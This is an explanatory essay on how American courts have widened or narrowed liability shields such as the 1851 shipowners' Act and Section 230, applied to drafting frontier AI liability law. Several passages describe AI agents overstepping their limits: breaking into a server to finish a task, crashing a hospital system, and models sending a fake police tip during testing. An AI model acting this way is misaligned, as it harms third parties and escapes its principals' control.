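# How Courts Reinterpret Early Liability Shields, and What That Means for Drafting Frontier AI Law

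## What a liability shield is and how courts come to change its reach

A liability shield is a statutory rule that blocks, limits or conditions lawsuits against a class of defendants. American legislatures have written shields for shipowners, nuclear plant operators, vaccine makers, gun manufacturers and websites, often when the industry was young or in trouble and its backers warned that ordinary lawsuits would drive investors away. The statutes tend to outlast those circumstances, and judges apply the same words for decades, often to products no legislator had seen. The protection can end up much larger or smaller than legislators expected.

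Lawmakers in the United States are again considering a liability shield, this time for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training. Judges will have to apply any shield that passes to systems nobody has built yet, and the older shields are the best evidence of how courts tend to do that.

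### The forms a shield can take

A person injured by a product normally brings a common-law claim, which rests on judge-made rules such as negligence or product liability rather than on a statute. The plaintiff files a complaint, the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it, each side demands documents and testimony from the other, and a few cases reach trial. Liability shields take effect at different stages of a lawsuit.

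| Form | Effect on the lawsuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | The defendant does not have to go through litigation at all, and can usually appeal at once if a judge disagrees | Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, for foreign governments |
| Defense to liability | The defendant can win on this ground, but has to litigate to get there | State Good Samaritan laws, for bystanders who give emergency aid |
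| Safe harbor | Protection lasts only while the defendant meets stated conditions | Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, for web hosts that take down infringing files on notice |
| Liability cap | A ceiling on the damages owed, with or without a fund that pays the rest | Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, for shipowners |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law on which the plaintiff relies | Medical Device Amendments of 1976, for makers of devices with federal premarket approval |

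One statute can combine these. The 1851 Act is a cap, but an owner who knew of the fault behind the accident loses the cap, so the Act works partly like a safe harbor. It also affects procedure. Once an owner files a petition under the Act, every related lawsuit must stop and all claimants must bring their claims in a single federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. For a family that has already sued in its own state court, the halt to its case may matter as much as the cap.

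### How an American court reads a statute

Judges start with the words of the statute. They apply any definitions it provides, give the remaining words their ordinary meaning at the time of enactment, and consider how the clause fits with its neighbors. Disputes arise when this leaves two plausible readings, or one plausible reading with an odd result. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) describes two main theories for resolving them. Purposivists ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve and prefer the reading that solves it. Textualists ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words, and they distrust purposes that no chamber voted on. Both accept that the legislature is supreme and that a judge's job is to carry out its law. The two theories overlap in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that textualist judges may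 also look at the problem Congress was addressing when they consider how a law operates.

Precedent then narrows the choice. A trial judge must follow the appeals court above, and the appeals court must follow the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court is slower to overturn its reading of a statute than its reading of the Constitution, on the theory that Congress can amend a statute it thinks the justices misread. Early cases on a shield are therefore unusually important. The first appellate opinion on a phrase can fix its reach for a century, even if the briefing was thin and the facts were unusual.

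Judges also use presumptions, which lawyers call canons of construction, and two of them bear directly on shields. Courts presume that a legislature leaves long-established common-law rules in place unless it addresses them directly. In fields that states have traditionally governed, including injury law, courts also presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. Both presumptions favor narrow readings of shields, though less strongly than they once did. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption against preemption to a statute with an express preemption clause. Congress can draft around a canon it anticipates. But judges disagree about which canons are valid and what they contain, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a drafter may not be able to tell which presumption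 a future court will apply.

### How the reach changes

When a shield's wording allows two readings, courts sometimes widen it by choosing the one that protects more defendants or bars more claims. Judges did this with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. In an older shipping case, *Richardson v. Harmon* (1911), the Supreme Court relied on an 1884 statute to let a vessel owner limit liability for damage to a structure on land, which the law then treated as a non-maritime wrong. Decades later, the Justice Department argued in a Supreme Court brief for restricting the limit to maritime wrongs, and discussed whether the Court should reconsider *Richardson*. It did so even though the government can claim the limit itself when sued over one of its own ships.

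Narrowing tends to be less visible. Courts narrowed the 1851 Act's protection through the condition for using the cap, not through the cap itself. An owner may limit liability only for losses that occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge", a phrase that courts have called elusive. When the owner was a single investor living far from the sea, courts asked what that person knew or took part in. A corporation knows things only through its staff, so judges had to decide whose knowledge counts. They chose executives, managers and superintendents with authority over the part of the business where the fault arose. They also held that an owner must pick a competent crew and repair defects that reasonable diligence would reveal. The lower the rank of the employees whose knowledge counts, the more easily a corporate owner loses the cap.

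A shield can also come to cover a new product without a judge stretching its words, because the product fits their usual meaning. In *In the Matter of the Complaint of Keys Jet Ski, Inc* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, considered a federal definition of "vessel" that includes any contrivance capable of transporting people on water, and a jet ski can do that.

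The law around a shield can also change while the shield's text and interpretation stay the same. In 1851, the corporation with limited shareholder liability was not yet the standard way to own a business, and shipowners could not buy modern forms of insurance. Federal judges have since pointed out that both came later and that the Act remained in force alongside them. Its formula is much the same as before, but shipowners now have it in addition to those two protections.

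### A test for departure from intent

A court reinterprets a liability shield when it gives the shield a wider or narrower reach than anyone can show its drafters meant. People who dislike a shield's present reach often allege this, but it is hard to prove. Proof requires evidence of what the legislature meant on the exact point in dispute, and a court reading that contradicts that evidence. It also requires checking that the legislature did not later write the court's reading into the statute, because from then on the reach is the legislature's own work. If the evidence shows only that the drafters never thought about the matter, the court has covered an unforeseen case, which may be a foolish result but does not contradict anyone's intent.

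Evidence of legislative intent varies in strength. The statute's text is the strongest, because it is the only thing that both chambers passed and the president signed. The court rulings that the legislature was responding to rank second. They were public before the vote, nobody could tailor them afterward, and they tie the statute to a concrete set of facts. Committee reports, which a legislative committee issues to explain a bill, rank third. Their authors knew the bill well, but the full chamber never votes on a report, and a staff member can add a sentence that would not have passed as statutory text. Sponsors' later recollections are the weakest. By the time anyone asks, a sponsor knows which side the recollection will help, and even an honest sponsor may confuse what the statute was meant to do with how it turned out.

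Judges also often cite a legislature's failure to amend a statute. This deserves little weight by itself, because Congress leaves statutes alone for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with approval.

### The 1851 Act put to the test

The core sentence of the Limitation of Liability Act limits the liability of "the owner of any vessel", for losses incurred without the owner's privity or knowledge, to the value of the owner's interest in the ship "and her freight then pending", meaning what the voyage earned. The sentence gives no date for the valuation. In its first case on the Act, *Norwich Co. v. Wright* (1871), the Supreme Court valued the ship after the accident. Oddly, this means that the more badly the ship is damaged, the less money is available to pay claims.

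There is decent evidence of what Congress was responding to. Members referred in debate to *New Jersey Steam Navigation Co. v. Merchants' Bank* (1848), in which the Supreme Court held a steamboat company liable for coin lost when its boat burned. They were worried about ruinous claims against commercial carriers, and the Court in *Norwich* accordingly described the Act's purpose as encouraging shipbuilding and attracting capital to it.

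In October 1912 the *Titanic*'s British owner, the White Star Line, asked a New York federal court to limit its liability to $91,805.54. The sum consisted of $85,212.41 in prepaid fares, $2,073.13 in cargo freight and about $4,520 for the lifeboats, which were nearly all that was left of the ship. The court's own valuation was slightly higher, at $97,772.12. By April 1913 claimants had filed 651 claims for $16,604,731.63, a total recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Decree* (1916). A fund equal to the court's valuation would have paid them about six-tenths of a cent on the dollar.

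The claimants got more than that by settling. After a trial in the summer of 1915, the two sides agreed on $664,000 (Library of Congress, 2022), which was nearly seven times the fund and about four cents on the dollar. In exchange, the claimants agreed that the owner had been without privity or knowledge. The judge wrote this into the decree and returned the money in the court's registry, less fees, to the company. The most famous finding under the Act was therefore a settlement term, and no judge ever decided the point on the evidence.

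The company could use an American statute only because of a ruling two years earlier. In 1914 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner of a British ship lost on the high seas could claim the American limit in American courts. Justice Holmes reasoned that the Act limits the remedy those courts will give, even where American law does not govern how the ship was operated. Justice McKenna thought that foreign law should set the amount. The ruling let a foreign line use a statute meant to draw capital into the domestic shipping industry. But "any vessel" plainly includes a British vessel, and the 1848 steamboat case did not concern nationality, so the statute's purpose is the only ground for saying that the Court departed from it, and that ground is not enough.

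In 1935 Congress addressed the near-empty fund by requiring owners of seagoing vessels to raise the share for deaths and injuries to at least $60 per ton of the ship if the fund could not cover every loss. For the *Titanic*, with a gross tonnage of 46,328, that would have come to roughly $2.8 million. Congress amended the Act again in 1936 and raised the rate to $420 per ton in 1984. The definition of a seagoing vessel excluded "pleasure yachts", which matters for jet skis.

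In February 1988 Roger and Bonnie Kays rented a seven-foot jet ski in Key West, Florida. Their 13-year-old son, Kevin, was riding it in crowded water when it hit a fishing boat, and he died of his injuries. The rental company and its co-owners petitioned under the 1851 Act to limit their liability and deposited $3,319, the value of the jet ski. In *Complaint of Keys Jet Ski, Inc* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida threw out the petition because it found the Act did not cover pleasure craft. The Eleventh Circuit reversed a year later. The judges said they might agree with the trial court about the Act's historical purposes, but they held that its text covered pleasure craft, noted that every reported appellate decision had applied it to them, and left any change to Congress. They did not decide whether the rental company could limit its liability to $3,319.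 That depended on privity or knowledge, which the trial court had never examined, so they sent the case back.

Letting owners of pleasure craft limit their liability did not depart from the Act's text. The trial court's contrary view has some support. The 1851 text excluded craft on rivers and inland waters, the 1848 case concerned a commercial carrier, and the 1886 amendment that brought in inland vessels listed canal boats, barges and lighters, all working craft. But that amendment covered "all vessels" and named the working craft only as inclusions. The pleasure-yacht exclusion is stronger evidence, because Congress had no reason to spare yacht owners the higher minimum for deaths unless it thought the Act already let them limit their liability. The judges left this argument in a footnote and relied on a weaker one, that Congress had not removed pleasure craft in later amendments. The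 bad result came from applying an old word to a new product. Grant Gilmore and Charles Black, in their 1957 treatise on admiralty law, had already called the Act "a charter of irresponsibility for a few wealthy individuals."

Congress addressed another part of the problem after the dive boat *Conception* burned off Santa Barbara, California, on September 2, 2019, killing 33 passengers and a crew member. The boat was a total loss (Insurance Journal, 2022), so the valuation rule left almost nothing to claim against. On December 23, 2022, President Biden signed an amendment that exempts "covered small passenger vessels" from the cap but keeps the general rule (Maritime Law Association of the United States, *Amendments to the Limitation of Liability Act*). The House had voted in 2010 to repeal the core of the Act, but the Senate took no further action. Defenders of the Act argue that most shipping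 nations have a similar limit and that marine insurers write their policies on the assumption that owners can use it.

That left the general rule in force on March 26, 2024, when the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, filed under the 1851 Act. They sought to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, the ship's estimated value after the accident, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Claimants would first have had to prove negligence or an unseaworthy ship. The companies would then have had to prove that they lacked privity or knowledge.

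Courts reached opposite results in two earlier collisions. The owner of a fishing vessel that hit an oil platform kept its liability limit. The captain had a clean record, and the judges treated his poor lookout and misuse of the radar as mistakes of navigation, even though the company had no rule on when to use the anti-collision alarm. The owner of the freighter that hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, killing 35 people, lost its limit because it had an unwritten policy of ignoring certain maritime regulations and had not taken proper care in choosing and training its crew.

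The *Dali* companies settled before a trial could determine where in that range their liability fell. Maryland received $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the ceiling. (Claims Journal's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of All Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge* (2026) gives $2.5 billion, but the state's own figure is more reliable.) The federal government received $102 million for cleanup, and the workers' families settled for undisclosed sums. Judge James Bredar then postponed the trial indefinitely (Kunzelman, 2026, *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*). Maryland's lawyers had weighed the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that they could get no more. The settlement amount therefore seems to have depended on insurance rather than on the 1851 Act. Federal prosecutors had also charged Synergy companies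 with, among other things, failing to report a hazardous condition to the Coast Guard, which probably made it harder to plead ignorance.

On August 25, 2026, Bredar dismissed most of the outstanding claims for economic loss, as Simpson (2026) reported in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*. He relied on *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), in which the Supreme Court barred recovery for financial losses that result from damage to someone else's property. Longshoremen who lost work and firms that paid more for shipping could not recover because they did not own the bridge, and the cap played no part. This protection for shipowners is not in the 1851 Act, so someone who read only the Act would not know about it.

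### Frontier AI law in December 2026

No federal statute yet shields frontier developers from lawsuits. The main state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require developers to assess severe risks and publish safety frameworks, but they do not limit what an injured person can recover. For now, such a person would mostly have to rely on common-law claims in state court. The pressure for change comes from Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, traces it through three steps. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. A December 2025 executive order then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. Congress has not enacted such a law, and its wording would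 determine whether it also displaced negligence and product liability suits.

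## Deciding whether developers need protection, and from which lawsuits

An analysis in Lawfare points out that tort law, the rules on wrongful injury that include negligence and product liability, already covers frontier developers by default. Drafters first have to choose whether to leave that default alone, protect developers who meet certain conditions, cap what developers owe while guaranteeing victims some payment, or bar most suits. Supporters of these options disagree in large part because they have different lawsuits in mind.

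### Four starting points

Leaving the default alone appeals to people who trust judges to adapt it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, expects that when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, lawsuits will place responsibility on "the people who made it."

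Ohm doubted that the default goes far enough and asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that a victim need not prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where a person must pay for resulting injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability only on frontier developers and only for catastrophic harm. The bill would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model had acted on its own.

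A law can protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for certain conduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies "authorized and overseen by government" certify developers who volunteer for it. Certified developers would get protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. In a typical case, a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, and the victim sues the developer because the criminal has no money. The protection gives companies a reason to accept outside review that no law requires of them. Illinois legislators have considered a version of this proposal in SB 3444. Its weak point is the word "misuse". If a customer gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent breaks into someone's server to finish it, a judge would have to decide whether the customer misused the agent.

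A cap with compensation addresses a different fear, that one accident or many similar claims will cost more than any company can pay. The House committee behind the 1986 vaccine act wanted injured children to receive awards "quickly, easily, and with certainty and generosity", which lawsuits seldom provide. Nuclear power has the best-known such scheme in America, and some people have proposed copying it for AI. Weil, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, agrees that existing tort law deters very large harms poorly. If a $10 billion judgment would bankrupt a company, the company has little more to lose from a $100 billion accident. That is a good argument for compulsory insurance or a fund, but it is also an argument against the cap, since a low cap weakens deterrence further.

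Few people explicitly ask for broad immunity. Those who come closest want Congress to displace state law because they expect inconsistent suits under fifty sets of rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made this case for a federal moratorium. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argued that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers most, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. The point about norms has some force, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and early juries would have little industry custom to go on. But juries faced the same difficulty with the first cars, and custom formed partly through their verdicts.

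These options can overlap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, reviewed several approaches to harm by AI agents in its *AI Liability Report* (2025) and called for research on combining them.

### The dispute in 2026

Developers have been offering cooperation in return for protection since at least March 2025, when OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules on frontier models, including liability protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite position in September 2026, telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent was also arguing against new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game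 for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, believe existing liability law would work better than regulation.

Relying on existing law presents two difficulties. First, most of it is state law, so Bessent's position fits with the White House's March recommendation on preemption only if the federal statute leaves common-law claims standing. Second, existing law may not reach the cases that worry people most. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes wrong, or how careful a developer must be. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acted without instructions. Weil warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody, developer or user, having to answer for it in court.

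Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill to close the gap for hacking. It would impose civil and criminal liability on the developers and operators of agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Accounts differ on the test for holding developers liable. Roll Call reported that Hawley's announcement referred to reckless design, while Stanciuc describes the test as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness means disregarding a serious risk that one knows about, and it is much harder to prove than negligence. If the final text used recklessness, and judges read it as replacing negligence claims, the bill would protect developers who were merely careless, even though it was written to expose developers to liability. A savings clause preserving common-law claims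 would prevent that.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on October 7 with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers strictly liable for harm by their agents, meaning they would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make suits easier for third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also wrote a draft AI bill that relies on voluntary federal standards and requires frontier developers to write risk plans before release.

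On the day Trahan published the CLAIM draft, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that starts from regulation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The framework has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Even without a liability clause, the audits would affect lawsuits. A developer that passed one would show the jury the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and could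 propose passing the audit as the condition for a safe harbor if Congress later considered one.

The fullest argument against a shield came from Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, at a March 18, 2026, Commerce Committee hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, gave two accounts of what went wrong with that law. In the first, Congress should never have granted immunity for users' posts, because courts would have worked out sensible rules case by case. In the second, the statute was defensible, and the error was a 1997 appeals court ruling that extended the immunity to platforms that knew about specific harmful posts and left them up. These accounts lead to different clauses, although Carson thinks the lesson is the same either way. If the first is right, the drafter should grant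 no immunity, and if the second is right, the drafter can grant some but must define it tightly.

Carson also argued that immunity stops the law from developing. Courts never worked out rules on platform liability because Section 230 ended the cases early, and Congress then found the statute almost impossible to amend. He called the statute a "meta-law" because it decides who will govern an industry instead of how. Some of this is overstated. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) observe in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that American courts have recently begun to get around Section 230 by treating addictive app features as defective products, though this took almost thirty years. Carson's claim that preemption without federal rules amounts to immunity also depends on wording, because a clause that displaced only AI-specific state statutes would still allow negligence suits.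 He did not reject all protection, and his alternatives included liability standards set by agencies for each category of risk, mandatory insurance, and safe harbors for developers who submit to outside review.

Replies to this camp focus on the need for uniform rules. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, answered Cantwell that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law, because a patchwork of rules proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, has also said that a federal standard must address the patchwork. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, accepts that someone must answer for harm but wants rules that "protect people without hampering innovation." The firm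 has a stake in those rules because it invests in AI companies. OpenAI, whose chief executive declined Hawley's invitation to testify, said it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open what liability rules it would want.

Thirty organizations that oppose shielding AI developers through broad preemption of state AI laws still acknowledged, in a February 4, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, that Section 230 "played an important role in the early internet" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Schonander and MacCarthy say that many people credit the exemption with making the modern internet possible. This is the best-known argument that shields help young industries, but it is hard to test because the exemption applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unshielded American internet for comparison. Europe soon adopted a similar rule, yet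 the largest platforms still grew up in the United States, so other causes must have mattered too.

### Evidence from other industries

The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), sent to a California working group on frontier models, argue that liability can reduce risk without discouraging innovation. Economists have better data on these effects for vaccines, aircraft and medical devices than for software. But vaccines and light aircraft were mature industries when Congress protected them from some lawsuits, so they are limited evidence about a new industry.

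Vaccines provide the strongest case for a shield. Plaintiffs filed nine product-liability suits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than two hundred a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 caused shortages. In a 1994 study, the economist Richard Manning separated the effect of litigation from other costs by comparing DTP with a vaccine that lacked the pertussis component, the target of most suits. He attributed most of DTP's price rise to litigation.

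Congress responded in 1986 with a federal program that pays for listed injuries without proof of fault, and it restricted the suits that families could bring afterward. The litigation crisis ended, but the number of manufacturers did not recover. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the country had run short of vaccines against eight of eleven childhood diseases from 2000 to 2002. Low prices and manufacturing trouble, among other things, kept supply fragile. The case shows that liability can drive a useful product off the market when claims far exceed sales, but not that frontier AI developers are in that position. Officials could also list a vaccine's known side effects in a table and fund payments with a tax on each dose, but nobody can yet write such a table for AI.

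Light aircraft are a weaker case. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes and parts more than 18 years old. American shipments of these planes had fallen from 17,811 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and they recovered to 2,816 in 2000. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, had promised to resume if the Act passed, and it did. But the economy was booming in those years, so the recovery can't all be credited to the Act based on a before-and-after comparison, and shipments were still only about a sixth of their peak.

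Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used a sharper design in a 2012 study, comparing planes just before and after they turned 18, when the owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer. Accidents became less likely after that point, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue. The finding applies to AI only where the injured person controls the risk. A pilot can pay for an extra inspection, but the patients in Hawley's emergency room can do nothing about the agent that crashed it. An 18-year period would also be pointless for AI, since few models stay in service for more than a few years.

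In a 1993 paper, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' product-liability insurance costs in the early 1980s with their spending on research and development. Spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels and fell at very high ones. At the sample average, liability costs raised research intensity, the share of sales spent on research, by 15 percent. One plausible reason is that companies facing lawsuits pay to design safer products. However, the study compares industries that differ in many ways, and using it to argue for or against a shield requires separate evidence of where AI developers fall on the curve.

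Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. In a 2017 study, they compared states before and after those states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Medical-device patenting fell, mostly among inventors in the states that passed the limits. With less fear of malpractice suits, doctors seem to have had less use for devices that reduce risk. In a 2022 study, they examined what happened after the maker of a failed jaw implant went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, which had sold the company the raw polymer. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, who needed the polymer, because the suppliers earned very little from them relative to the risk of lawsuits. Patenting of implants dropped by roughly a third relative to other medical devices. In 1998, Congress gave such suppliers a narrow shield, which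 they lose if they also made the implant or failed to meet the buyer's specifications.

Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to businesses it knows little about, and it might refuse to sell to hospitals if it could be sued over every hospital accident. But DuPont had no part in designing the jaw implant, whereas a developer trains the behavior that its customers buy. The comparison therefore supports protecting a developer when a customer's own modification caused the injury, but offers little reason to protect it from suits over how the model itself behaves.

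### Choosing the harm, the plaintiff and the problem to fix

A drafter should first be able to describe the injury. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. No customer had misused the models, so a shield limited to customer misuse would not apply. A model bill limited to catastrophic harm would not apply either. A negligence suit might fail even without a shield, because the loss was mostly staff time and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, as claimants in the Baltimore bridge case found. A clause covering "harms from AI" would require a judge to apply the same rule to this incident, a teenager's suicide and a sabotaged power grid.

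Who is suing matters because developers already have some protection from their own customers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) includes a finding that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test the models. A contract cannot bind a stranger, so a statutory shield makes the largest difference when the people suing never agreed to one, such as bystanders, hospital patients or the owners of hacked servers. The Institute for Law & AI singles out the same group as most in need of clear liability rules. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked whether responsibility should follow each company's ability to find and reduce the risk. For harm to strangers, that test would usually place responsibility on the developer or the business that deployed the model, and hardly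 ever on the victim.

Ordinary tort law may impose too little liability, because nobody had the required intent or because the harm exceeds the company's assets. Weil (2026) takes that view in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* and proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems. A liability shield cannot fix that problem. Tort law may also impose too much liability, and each cause calls for a different clause. Suits over other people's crimes call for a defense for customer misuse, conflicting duties in different states call for one federal standard of care, and claims far larger than sales call for a liability cap backed by a fund. A developer asking for any of these protections should have to show, as Lederle could in the 1980s, how many suits it faces, what they could cost compared with its sales, and which product it would otherwise withdraw.

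## Naming the protected conduct: how "publisher or speaker" widened after 1996

A legislature that shields some conduct from lawsuits can list the protected acts, or it can use an existing legal term and rely on past rulings to define it. In Section 230, Congress took the word "publisher" from defamation law. Within just over two years, courts had relied on that word to protect America Online (AOL) from liability in one case for posts that a victim had repeatedly complained about, and in another for a gossip column that AOL had paid for.

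### Two libel suits and the text they produced

Defamation law can hold a newspaper responsible for a libel on its pages even without proof that its editors knew about it. A bookstore or newsstand, which lawyers call a distributor, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein 2023) traces the statute to two cases in which judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a distributor.

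In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Judge Leisure granted summary judgment to CompuServe, an early online service that carried an allegedly libelous newsletter in one of its forums. An outside contractor managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online. Leisure wrote that the company had "no more editorial control" over it than a library would have. He therefore treated CompuServe as a distributor and found no evidence that it knew about the alleged libel.

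Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as family-friendly. It screened posts for offensive language with software, issued content guidelines and let "Board Leaders" delete messages. In October 1994 someone used its Money Talk board to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995), a New York trial judge, held that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, although users were posting 60,000 messages a day. Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but thought that Prodigy's own choices made it an exception. He doubted that other services would stop moderating, because customers who wanted a family-oriented service would presumably pay enough to cover the legal risk.

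Two members of the House expected services to do this. In *Section 230* (2022), Christopher Cox, a former Republican congressman from California, recalls reading about the ruling in the news and writing a bill with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, so that services would not be punished for good-faith moderation. Cox says no company or lobbyist contacted either of them.

Their bill now appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its operative part is subsection (c). Under (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", which includes websites and online forums, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." Under (c)(2), no provider or user "shall be held liable" for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise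 objectionable", or for giving others the tools to block such material. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps to create a post has no protection for it under (c)(1).

Congress did not define "publisher", and the word "distributor" does not appear in Section 230. Rozenshtein notes that Congress could have reversed Ain's ruling and done nothing more by barring courts from treating a service as a publisher because it moderates content. Congress left out that limit, so (c)(1) must do more than reverse the ruling, but the text does not make clear how much more.

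### Zeran v. America Online

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unidentified person used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post. He could not change his number because he ran his business from home. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to print a retraction. More advertisements followed, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first post on air and urged listeners to call, and Zeran received many death threats.

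Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, about ten weeks after Section 230 took effect. He did not sue whoever wrote the posts, saying that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify them. AOL raised the new statute as a defense. Zeran argued that distributors could still be liable because Congress had used only the word "publisher", and that AOL was a distributor that knew about the posts because he had told it.

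The trial judge rejected this, calling distributor liability "merely a species" of publisher liability, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, agreed. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson (1997) began with the elements of a defamation claim. Nobody can be liable for defamation without publishing something, and the leading treatise on torts counted booksellers and others who spread someone else's words as publishers, though with less responsibility. AOL was therefore a publisher under defamation law, whichever standard of fault applied. Zeran's complaints did not change that, because a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to publish, edit or withdraw the post, and Wilkinson regarded these as a publisher's decisions.

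He also thought that liability after notice would defeat the statute's purpose. Each complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment about whether the post was defamatory. A service could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would usually take it down. Anyone who disliked a post could create the threat of a lawsuit for free by sending a notice. And a service that screened its own boards would expose itself to more suits, as under Ain's ruling, because it would learn of more bad posts.

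Courts presume that Congress leaves common-law rules in place unless it addresses them directly, and this presumption favored Zeran. Wilkinson answered that Congress had addressed them directly by using the word "publisher", which he had just read to include distributors. The presumption has little effect when the disputed word comes from the common law, because a judge who adopts the broad meaning will find that Congress addressed the rule directly.

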